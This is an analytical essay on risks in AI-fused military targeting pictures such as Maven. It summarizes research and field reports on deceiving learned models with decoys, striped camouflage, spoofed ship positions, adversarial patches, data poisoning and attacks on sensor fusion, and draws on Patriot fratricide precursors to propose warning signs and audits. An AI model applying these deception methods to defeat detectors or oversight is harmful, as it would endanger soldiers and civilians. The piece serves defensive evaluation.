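The comparison appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shootdown. Investigators of the shootdown found over-reliance on technology, which the comparison associates with the Army. The Navy had been warning sailors for more than 30 years that IFF can fail, but the operators on duty that morning did not know that theirs was failing.

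## Enemy deception of the fused picture

The inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns blamed faults, radar interference and procedures. No enemy had tried to make the Tornado look like a missile. A staff using an AI-fused picture may face an enemy who looks for the models' errors and repeats any trick that works.

An error rate from accidents or ordinary tests is a poor guide to what an enemy can do if it can test disguises in advance. Suppose a detector misses a parked launcher in 5 percent of ordinary views, and the enemy tries 20 disguises on a similar model. If each disguise has an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If one does work, the enemy can use it on every launcher.

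*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) compared random and deliberate interference with a model that recognizes military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, the detailed ground images that aircraft and satellites make with radar. The simulation placed four metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. Random placements fooled the model 7.4 percent of the time, but placements that an algorithm optimized against the model fooled it 69.1 percent of the time. An engineer who tested only random clutter would have underestimated the enemy's success rate by a factor of about nine.

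The simulated attacker knew exactly how the model worked, which a real enemy might not. But placements optimized against this model also fooled a second model, AlexNet, 76.9 percent of the time, so keeping a model secret may not protect it. A third model, MobileNetV2, was much harder to fool. The simulation assumed precise placement and ignored radar shadows. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack.

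### What the enemy wants and how it can get it

An enemy may want to hide a real target, create a false one, make a friend or civilian look hostile, or destroy trust in the picture. Hiding a launcher lets it survive to fire, and creating a false one wastes a missile and endangers anyone nearby. Making a friend or civilian look hostile most resembles the mistaken shootdowns, because the wrong label leads a force to kill people it meant to spare. Lost trust can be just as dangerous if users start to ignore correct labels.

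There are four main routes to these aims:

- Physical decoys and camouflage change what the sensors detect.
- False position or identity signals change what an object appears to report about itself.
- Adversarial inputs are patterns that somebody has designed to mislead a learned model, often ones that would not fool a person.
- Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, so the model is wrong before anyone uses it.

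### Decoys and camouflage

Russia uses Chinese-made inflatable copies of jets, tanks and missile launchers, according to a Telegraph investigation summarized in El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026). Some aircraft copies cost only a few hundred dollars. Manufacturers also advertise models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, and shelters that give off heat as if they had vehicles inside. Ukraine builds its own decoys from wood and other cheap materials.

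The number of decoys Russia has bought is unknown. The Telegraph found at least $121.8 million of Chinese imports in the relevant customs category, but that category also covers camping equipment and other civilian goods, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*.

Decoys are common in the air too. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* describes unarmed Russian drones that carry a radar-reflecting lens, which makes them look like armed ones on radar. According to press reports, they make up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* describes a more elaborate American decoy that flies ahead of real aircraft and sends back radar signals that imitate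 a fighter's size and engines.

Decoys also weaken one of the main remedies for false alarms, a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold works because ordinary lookalikes tend to score lower than real targets, but a good decoy scores as high as a real target. In the earlier example of a search through 100,000 objects, the stricter threshold left 700 right nominations and 99 wrong ones. If the enemy adds 500 decoys and the model flags 70 percent of them, as it does with real targets, it makes 350 more wrong nominations. The share of nominations that are right falls from 88 percent to 61 percent.

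Deliberate targeting allows more time, which should help here. A staff that watches a site for days may notice that the launcher never moves and nobody services it. But each check uses drones and analysts, and according to El Español, the decoys are meant partly to force Ukraine to verify every target.

Camouflage against learned models has also reached the field. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Russia has painted military trucks with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, explains that the stripes make a truck unlike the images in the model's training data, though a person can still easily recognize it. Engineers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but the Russians can then change the pattern, and a truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared.

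Russia had earlier laid tires on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane. Her remark is the best public sign that such tricks work on military models, but she gave no numbers. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology program, declined to discuss how the striped trucks had affected its drones.

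Retraining a model to recognize disguised trucks can put civilians at risk. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses. A model trained to detect only green trucks will miss striped ones, but retraining it to detect trucks with any paint may make it flag more civilian trucks on the same roads. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles involved the same trade-off. An enemy that disguises its trucks can therefore endanger civilians without trying to make them look hostile.

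### False positions and identities

Most of the public evidence on false signals comes from shipping. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* distinguishes between falsifying data about one's own ship and falsifying data about someone else's.

Smugglers fake their own ships' data to hide. The Kingsway evaded the authorities for more than four years while trading oil with North Korea, partly by broadcasting false positions and changing its name and identification number. The tanker Skipper, which the US Coast Guard boarded in December 2025, had falsified its position three times that year, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026).

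Faking a friendly ship's broadcasts can make it look like an aggressor. *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*, in The National Interest, reports that in 2021 an analyst noticed a pattern in the false tracks of some Swedish navy ships, then found it in the tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels. He confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. Some of the false tracks put warships in disputed waters, Engadget reports. No attack is known to have followed, but a fused picture that included these broadcasts would have shown an intrusion that never happened.

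False signals can also leave users unsure what to believe. During the Iran war, ships with names such as "Jersey Devil 404" and "Dead Wallet Crew" appeared near the Strait of Hormuz on erratic, clearly false tracks. Seatrade-Maritime's *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* says that nobody knows who invented them or why. Few people would mistake these ships for warships, but a user who sees enough false tracks may start to doubt the real ones.

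Software that looks for false tracks also raises false alarms. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) reports that a simple search for ships that suddenly jump to a new position finds many such jumps. Some appear because different vessels use the same placeholder number, under labels such as "NATO SHIP". Others may be errors in decoding the signal. If a staff treated every jump as enemy deception, it would discard many genuine tracks.

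Soldiers can also plant a false position by voice. The War on the Rocks article describes how its author, in a command post at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025, pretended over the radio to be calling for help from a nearby trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers, who had intercepted the call, coming out of a bunker to check. A fusion system that processed the intercept might have recorded Ukrainian troops in a trench that the Russians were holding.

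### Inputs that mislead a learned model

Researchers have studied adversarial inputs for more than a decade, but mostly by editing images on a computer. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patterns outdoors. They placed the patterns on or around three cars, filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 meters up, and measured how far a vehicle detector's confidence fell.

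| Position of the pattern | Fall in confidence, edited images | Fall in confidence, printed patterns on a street |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% |
| Around the car | 86% | 25–57% |

The position that worked best on the computer did worse outdoors, so digital results can't be assumed to hold in the field. The roof pattern was also unreliable in a car park, where it lowered confidence by anywhere from 25 to 79 percent. Random patterns on the roof lowered confidence by 29 percent in the edited images, so part of the effect comes from just covering the car.

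The test favored the attacker, since Woo and Lee designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector, an older single-camera model called YOLOv3. Their experiment is still one of the more realistic ones. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also reports real-world tests, but on 1:24 scale model cars.

Radar images also limit the attacker. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) finds that they contain so little information that an effective change tends to be visible. How much this protects a staff depends on whether anyone looks at the images. Lemeire and colleagues note that people find radar images hard to interpret, which is a reason militaries use software to analyze them.

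### Corrupted training data

An enemy who can alter a model's training images or their labels could teach it to miss a type of launcher, or to confuse a friendly vehicle with a hostile one. No confirmed case involving a military targeting model appears to be public. Branko Ruzic argues in Small Wars Journal that test teams should try to poison a model's data before deployment, and that contractors should have to document the source of every training set.

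An enemy might be able to corrupt the training data without having access to it. Suppose an aircraft destroys a decoy launcher and an analyst records it as a real one. If engineers add those images to the next training set, the new model will learn to identify the decoy as a launcher. War on the Rocks predicts that a decoy's advantage will be short because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a known fake. That is right only if someone has correctly identified the fakes. If Maven's engineers retrain models overnight, as they did in 2022, they have little time to check.

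### Whether fusion protects against deception

A fused picture uses many sensors, so an enemy may have to fool several at once. Whether they must depends on how the software combines the sensors and on what the enemy wants.

Suppose an enemy has an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each of two sensors. The software might require both sensors to report an object, or it might accept a report from either.

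| Rule | Chance of creating a false target | Chance of hiding a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report it | 9% | 51% |
| One sensor is enough | 51% | 9% |

An enemy would have a 30 percent chance of achieving either kind of deception against a single sensor. Compared with that, each rule for combining sensors makes one kind harder and the other easier. The software can do better by showing when the sensors disagree. Either kind of deception would then fool it completely only 9 percent of the time, and in another 42 percent of cases it would show a conflict. Someone would have to resolve those conflicts, and an enemy could easily create many of them to keep analysts busy.

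Fusion protects against deception when the sensors measure physically different things, because a deception that changes one kind of evidence can leave another untouched. In 2023 Russia painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at its Engels air base. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* points out that radar images would show they were flat. Engadget reports that the false warship tracks all came from receivers on shore, while satellites showed the ships' real positions. SkyTruth's *Systematic data analysis reveals false vessel tracks* (2021) describes using satellite images to confirm which tracks were false.

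Fusion also makes deception more expensive, which may be the best argument for it. War on the Rocks puts high-end inflatable armored vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000 and says adding radio emitters to decoys is not cheap. An enemy who has to imitate shape, heat and radio signals can afford fewer decoys than one who only has to fool a camera.

If one object imitates several signals, the sensors' errors are no longer independent. Suppose a decoy has a 30 percent chance of fooling the camera and the same chance of fooling the infrared sensor. If the errors were independent, it would fool both 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if a decoy that fools the camera also fools the infrared sensor 80 percent of the time, the chance of fooling both rises to 24 percent (0.3 × 0.8).

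Fusion can also fail because the software relies mostly on one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered either the camera data or the radar data in recordings from cars, but never both. The table gives the resulting loss in average precision, a standard score for object detection, for the two detectors they tested.

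| Change to the data | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vertical blur on the front camera | 25% | 25% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% | 3% |
| False radar points added, half as many as the real ones | 2% | 7% |

The camera figures may understate the problem. The dataset's cars have six cameras, but Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera's images. Under most kinds of blur, the loss leveled off at about 25 percent, and radar did not make up for it. One would expect that plateau if the blur had wiped out nearly everything the front camera contributed while the other five kept working.

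Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of false radar points partly to the way such detectors match their data. The software first proposes objects from the camera image, then keeps only the radar points that fit one of them, so it discards a false radar point with no visible object behind it. But if camouflage hides a real vehicle from the camera, the software may discard the true radar points for the same reason. The fused picture would then show neither the vehicle nor any disagreement between the sensors, even though the radar had detected the vehicle.

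An enemy can attack the step that matches images from different sensors. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked detectors that combine visible and infrared images, including drone images of vehicles. In one test, a camouflage pattern alone hid the vehicle 44 percent of the time. When they also shifted the vehicle's infrared image slightly away from its visible one, the rate rose to 60 percent because the detector could no longer line up the two.

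Zhu and colleagues made that shift by editing the infrared images, not by altering a vehicle. The shift simulates the mismatch that arises when two sensors record a moving scene at slightly different times, so the experiment shows that matching is fragile but not that an enemy can exploit it at will. They also found that fusion often helped against older attacks that changed only the vehicle's appearance, because the other sensor still recorded enough evidence to find it. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports an outdoor test in which a single pattern on a real car deceived visible-infrared detectors, though its effect varied with distance and viewing angle.

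In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera images and lidar (laser ranging) data of 400 recorded driving scenes, and the detector accepted 85.5 percent of them as real. But they copied the objects from real scenes and placed them perfectly in both sets of data, so the experiment assumed that the hardest part of the attack had already succeeded. They also built their system around PointPillars, a detector designed for lidar alone, so the false camera images may have contributed little. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a detector has no basis for rejecting a false object if the data from its sensors match.

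None of these experiments tested a military fusion system, and a driving model that combines two sensors on one car differs greatly from a platform that combines satellite images, intercepts and old records. Still, a buyer could test Maven in a similar way by removing or falsifying one source at a time, then checking whether the label changes and whether the screen shows the user that the remaining sources disagree.

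## Warning signs the cases predict

Soldiers, testers and reporters saw the Patriot system misidentify aircraft as missiles, or display missiles that did not exist, before it killed anyone in 2003. If errors like these usually come before a deadly one, a staff using an AI-fused picture could look for them and act in time.

### What people saw before 2003

In the first week of the 1991 air war against Iraq, Patriot batteries detected 20 false targets, according to GulfLINK. They fired 22 or 24 missiles at false targets, depending on the count. An Army official later admitted that stray signals from American equipment had caused the problem. Signals from radar planes, jamming pods on fighters and airport radars entered the Patriot radar through its open back, and faulty software treated them as targets.

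The Army responded to this warning by changing the software and putting makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars. Units also switched to manual engagement, so the computer no longer decided when to fire. GulfLINK found no evidence that Patriots fired at false targets after January 23, six days after the air war began. But the Defense Science Board found that by 2003 Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic again.

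Another fault from the same war shows that noticing a problem and fixing it may not be enough. Patriot's tracking became less accurate the longer a battery ran, and the Army learned of this from Israeli data about two weeks before it led to deaths. Engineers wrote a correction, which reached Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on February 26, according to a congressional investigation quoted in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The day before, a battery there that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which killed 28 Americans in their barracks.

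John Hawley, the Army psychologist, heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991 and then urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be cautious with automatic mode. Hawley says he "got nowhere", so he put the argument into his 1992 paper. The Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, so few people could have known about his warning at the time.

More people could have known about the tests. In *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Boese cites a military spokesperson who said Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation. In an April 2002 exercise, 11 months before the Tornado shootdown, Patriot again engaged friendly forces in simulation. IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises.

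In his 2007 review of two decades of Patriot assessments, Hawley explains why such results led to so little change. Evaluators often dismissed operators' mistakes as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and usually nobody fixed them. Army rules made these mistakes easy to dismiss. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the program manager had to write a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitored its progress. For a training fault, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible for training, which did not have to respond.

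In February 2003, a Dallas television crew joined a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that soldiers were watching a missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told the crew they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer said the daily reports he was writing about false tracks went to higher command. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but an internal Army report later found that nobody had shared its experience with Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

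Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes an air battle log entry from about 12 hours before the Tornado shootdown, which reports that a battery in automatic mode had fired at a false track before its crew could stop it. This doesn't fit Hawley's count of 11 Patriot engagements, nine against real missiles and two against aircraft. Either the log entry is wrong or the count leaves out at least one missile fired at a false track.

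### Between the two shootdowns

A day or two after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot flying south of Najaf noticed that a ground radar had locked on to his jet. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it. Fox News dates the strike to March 25 and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* to March 24, perhaps because of time zones.

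The accounts also differ on whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times says it had locked on in preparation for a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says its crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic, and that the software had apparently recognized the F-16 as friendly. If so, only the pilot made a dangerous mistake. But what the crew took for mortar fire may have been the F-16's own missile. The Register quotes Riggs, who was there, as saying that everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

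Either version should have worried commanders, because an American pilot could not tell a Patriot radar from an Iraqi one. Riggs was embedded with the battalion that shot down the F/A-18C just over a week later, so some of its soldiers had probably seen how easily a misidentification could happen.

Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stopped using the system until it knew why Patriot was shooting down planes. Stopping would probably have saved the F/A-18C's pilot but exposed soldiers to Iraqi missiles. Commanders instead ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, which was meant to add a check before firing but did nothing about the false tracks.

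Riggs reports that a second battery nearly shot down the jet flying with the F/A-18C. That jet's symbol changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. The battery was farther from the front and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite an order to launch. The soldiers who hit the F/A-18C could have opened the same kind of data and seen whether the track was moving like a missile or an aircraft, but their missiles launched before anyone looked.

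The next day, the battery that had hit the F/A-18C saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. Its officers had the authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, so they did nothing. These details come from unnamed Army sources and nobody can check them against recordings because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

### Signs to look for in a fused picture

A useful warning sign is one that a staff can see and count before anyone dies. The staff should also know what harmless causes could produce it. The table applies the earlier cases to an AI-fused picture.

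| Sign | Case behind it | What to measure | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses closed without a change | The F-18 nearly shot down in Kuwait; the F-16 | Near misses per 1,000 nominations, and how many led to a fix of the cause | Commanders and safety staff | People have started reporting harmless events |
| Labels that flip or duplicate | "Unknown" became a missile; 15 missiles at once | Label changes without new evidence, and duplicate records, per 1,000 objects | Engineers with access to logs | The software is correcting earlier mistakes |
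| Confirmation from one origin | Patriot units that agreed about the F/A-18C | Share of confirmed targets whose sources go back to one image, record or model | Analysts with full provenance | Other sources exist but are too secret to display |
| Overrides fall with no evidence that accuracy has risen | Patriot crews trained to trust the system | Rejected nominations, and accuracy in a random sample | Commanders and auditors | The model really has improved |
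| Review time shrinks as volume grows | The school at Minab | Working time per target, by target type | Commanders and engineers | Software has removed clerical work |
| Old data behind fresh labels | Belgrade and Minab | Age of the newest evidence about what the object is | Analysts and auditors | Bridges and runways rarely change their use |
| Known test failures accepted at fielding | Patriot's errors in 2000 and 2002 | Unresolved test findings, and how many users know about them | Testers and Congress | Engineers have fixed the fault but not retested it |
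| Users cut off from other channels | The Tornado battery's radio relay | Share of reviewers who can reach another source in time | Users and exercise staff | The old channels carried the same data |
| Evidence that nobody opens | The unread flight data on the F/A-18C | Share of approvals in which a reviewer opened the evidence | Engineers with access to logs | The reviewer already knew the target |
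| Decisions that nobody can replay | Broken Patriot data recorders | Share of decisions with complete logs | Investigators | A temporary equipment failure |

In a fused picture, a near miss could be an approved target that someone later removed because its label was wrong. Removing it protects the people at that location but doesn't fix the cause of the error. If the label came from an old record, the staff should search for other records of the same age and type. They should also warn other commands, which may have approved targets from the same source.

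The age of a record is easy to measure wrongly. If an analyst corrects the spelling of a building's name, the database shows an edit from today, even if nobody has checked the building's use since 2013. A measure based on edit dates would improve with each such correction.

Reviewers may officially have ways to check a label outside the fused picture but be unable to use them. According to Military.com, the soldiers in Iraq had only malfunctioning cell phones for asking other batteries whether a track was real. An exercise could test this by timing how long reviewers take to verify a label without the fused picture.

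Test findings can go unresolved for years. In 2007 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, was still asking the Army to act on its 2005 recommendation to test air defenses in large exercises with many types of aircraft. DOT&E later reported that in ground tests of new software, Patriot again misclassified some targets and engaged some it should have left alone. The office also said the Army had dropped parts of a related field test for lack of time and money. A staff should track how long each finding has been open and whether later tests could have detected the same error.

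### Planting known errors

An override rate alone cannot show whether people are still checking. Suppose reviewers reject 80 of every 1,000 nominations, and later only 20. The model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. To find out, a staff can plant nominations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security uses a similar test: software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

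In the table, reviewers handle 1,000 real nominations and 50 planted errors. For simplicity, they never reject a correct nomination.

| | At first | Later, if the model improves | Later, if reviewers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among real nominations | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Real nominations rejected | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong labels approved | 20 | 5 | 80 |
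| Planted errors caught | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The override rate is the same in both later cases, but the planted errors show that one staff approves 16 times as many wrong labels as the other.

The results can also provide an estimate of how many real errors got through. If *c* is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and *R* is the number of real errors they catch, then

*real errors approved* ≈ *R* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

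Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70 percent. They also reject 70 real nominations that later checks confirm were wrong. The formula gives 70 × 0.3 / 0.7, so about 30 real errors got through.

That estimate is rough because 50 is a small sample. The true catch rate could reasonably be from about 56 to 81 percent, which would mean between 16 and 55 approved errors. A small sample also makes it harder for a staff to notice a decline quickly. With 50 planted errors a week, a fall from 40 caught to 30 would probably stand out from chance, but a fall from eight to six out of ten could easily be luck.

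The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Suppose a staff plants 40 obvious errors, such as a bus labelled as a tank, and ten outdated records of buildings that are now clinics or schools. If reviewers catch 38 of the obvious errors but only one outdated record, their overall score is 78 percent, even though they missed nine of the ten errors of the kind that reportedly led to the strike at Minab. The staff should report a separate score for each type of error.

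Planting false targets in a live system is dangerous because one could end up on a real strike list. In a safer design, the software would remove each planted target as soon as a reviewer decides on it, and block it again when planners assign weapons. Using a separate training copy would avoid this risk, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder. Testing in the live system also gives reviewers who expect planted errors a reason to keep checking.

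No public account of Maven seems to describe such a test. The Army had a similar problem with Patriot in 2003. According to Riggs, Raytheon's trainer told the battalion that he could not reproduce the false tracks for training, so crews could not practice telling them from real missiles.

### How the four differences affect the signs

Changing labels are probably a weaker warning sign with learned classifiers than with Patriot, because a detector may have only one satellite image of a parked truck. If it labels the truck a launcher, the label will stay the same until a new image arrives. Engineers can crop or darken the image slightly to see whether the label changes, but a label that stays the same may still be wrong.

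The F/A-18C case shows how dangerous a steady error can be. Riggs's sources say that the track looked unlike any false track the soldiers had seen. Several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and the system displayed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the soldiers' own battery. Soldiers who had learned to spot the usual false tracks may have found this one especially convincing. Similarly, a staff that learns to distrust flickering labels could trust a wrong label because it is steady.

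Retraining a model weakens the evidence from earlier tests. An unresolved finding about Patriot's software applied until engineers changed it, which could take years. An image model may change overnight, so last month's test may have covered a version no longer in use. Test results should therefore specify the model version.

Near misses are easier to overlook when a system has many users, unless somebody collects the reports. If 20 commands each remove one wrong target that came from the same faulty record, each may treat it as an isolated mistake, but someone who sees all 20 reports will recognize the pattern. Collecting them is easier on a shared platform than it was for Patriot units in Jordan and Kuwait, provided users report why they removed a target.

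Review time is harder to interpret when targeting is slower, because a target may wait on a list for three weeks while people work on it for only ten minutes. The staff should measure working time and record whether anyone requested new evidence.

Enemy deception is the biggest gap in this list. An enemy with a disguise that works could save it for the first day of a war, and until then overrides, label changes and the results of planted errors would all look normal. An enemy could also set off the warning signs on purpose, using cheap decoys to cause constant disagreement between sensors. Analysts might then learn to ignore such disagreement before a real attack. A staff can reduce this risk by having its own deception team design some of the planted errors, but that team can plant only the tricks it thinks of.

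### Quiet years and missing denominators

All these precursors look obvious now because we know what happened in 2003, but the same signs may have been present in many years when nothing went wrong. The false tracks and close calls of 1991 came 12 years before the deaths, and an officer who predicted a fratricide every year would have been wrong most of the time. Hawley writes that his field is very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with a system but very weak at predicting how many they will make or when.

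A system with a known test failure can also succeed in combat. Patriot was used in the 2003 war although tests had not shown that it could fire two of its newest interceptors, PAC-3s, at one target in quick succession, as doctrine required. Engineers had corrected a software fault linked to an early failure. According to DOT&E, Patriot then used this two-shot method successfully against two real missiles. If it had failed, investigators would probably have called the missing test result a clear warning.

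Testing whether a sign predicts accidents requires counting the cases in which it appeared and no accident followed. Suppose 100 commands use a fused picture, two of them strike the wrong building, and review times had fallen at both. If review times fell at only ten commands, two of those ten had an accident and none of the other 90 did, so the sign would be well worth acting on. If review times fell at 95 commands, the accident rate among them was 2.1 percent, hardly more than the overall rate of 2 percent. Investigators who examined only the two accidents would find the same evidence in either case.

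Years without an accident can mislead, because there may have been few chances for one. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot crews in tests still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. He mentions no later fratricides, but the Air Force had kept control over Patriot's firing, and a battery that seldom fires has little chance to hit the wrong aircraft.

Counts of complaints and near misses need to be compared with how much the system is used. Harper reported that Maven's users had roughly doubled between January and September 2026. If complaints about wrong labels also doubled, the rate per user would be unchanged. If near misses rose from five in 1,000 nominations to ten in 5,000, the rate would have fallen from 5 to 2 per 1,000, though people might also have stopped reporting some of them.

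A report of zero wrong targets should also state how many strikes were checked. If analysts check 300 randomly chosen strikes and find no wrong targets, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, since at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰). A 1 percent error rate across the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would mean 130 wrong targets.

The hindsight objection is a good reason not to shut down a system whenever one warning sign appears, but a much weaker reason to do nothing, because checking can take little time. If a staff responds to a sign by rechecking 50 random nominations at half an hour each, a false alarm takes up 25 hours of work. The staff can then decide whether to suspend the system based on the errors it finds.

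### What outsiders can see in 2025 and 2026

Three of the signs appear in officials' accounts of the Pentagon's Minab inquiry: old data, less time to finalize targets, and heavy reliance on software. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials describe an accumulation of small decisions and missed opportunities rather than one catastrophic mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency in May, but it is unclear how much of the inquiry the public will see. The accounts emerged after the strike, too late to help anyone outside the military prevent it.

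There is also some evidence that users have fewer separate channels. Maven has replaced several older systems. This is harmless if they displayed the same data, but could remove a useful check if they did not. However, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Defense One that commanders now receive satellite images with detected targets in minutes instead of hours, so some evidence should be more recent.

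Palantir's new function for finding doubtful targets has reportedly flagged some anomalies. We can't tell whether this is reassuring or alarming without knowing how many records it searched and how many of the anomalies proved to be real errors.

The most detailed recent audit concerns a different platform, Advana, which collects data from across the Defense Department. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports the department inspector general's findings on Stanley's office, which is responsible for the platform. The office had connected 78 of 387 source systems without data-sharing agreements. It did not adequately check that incoming data were accurate and complete, and it did not notify the owners of source systems when transfers failed. The office rejected 10 of the auditors' 12 recommendations.

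The audit's findings concern the kind of checks that would catch an outdated or incomplete record before it reached a fused picture, although Advana is not a targeting system and the audit did not show that its data were wrong. Officials said they had not believed that the standards applied to every source system, and they blamed staff shortages. The findings also matter for future military use because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the creation of a War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence, separate from Advana's financial functions.

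Test reports have become harder for the public to find. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by mid-August the Pentagon had removed the links to its annual reports, citing operational security. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the website and posted its own copies. According to Legis1's summary of a June Government Accountability Office report, test office staff told auditors that cuts could increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with unresolved limitations. This concern applies to testing in general and is not a finding about Maven.

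There seem to be no public figures for Maven on near misses, label changes, overrides, unopened evidence or confirmations that come from one source. Inspectors with access to complete logs could calculate most of these without changing how anyone works. The military has a good reason to keep the detailed results secret, since an enemy could learn from them which type of decoy is rarely caught and use it. But the military could give those results to the congressional committees that oversee it, and publish an overall catch rate without naming the types of target.
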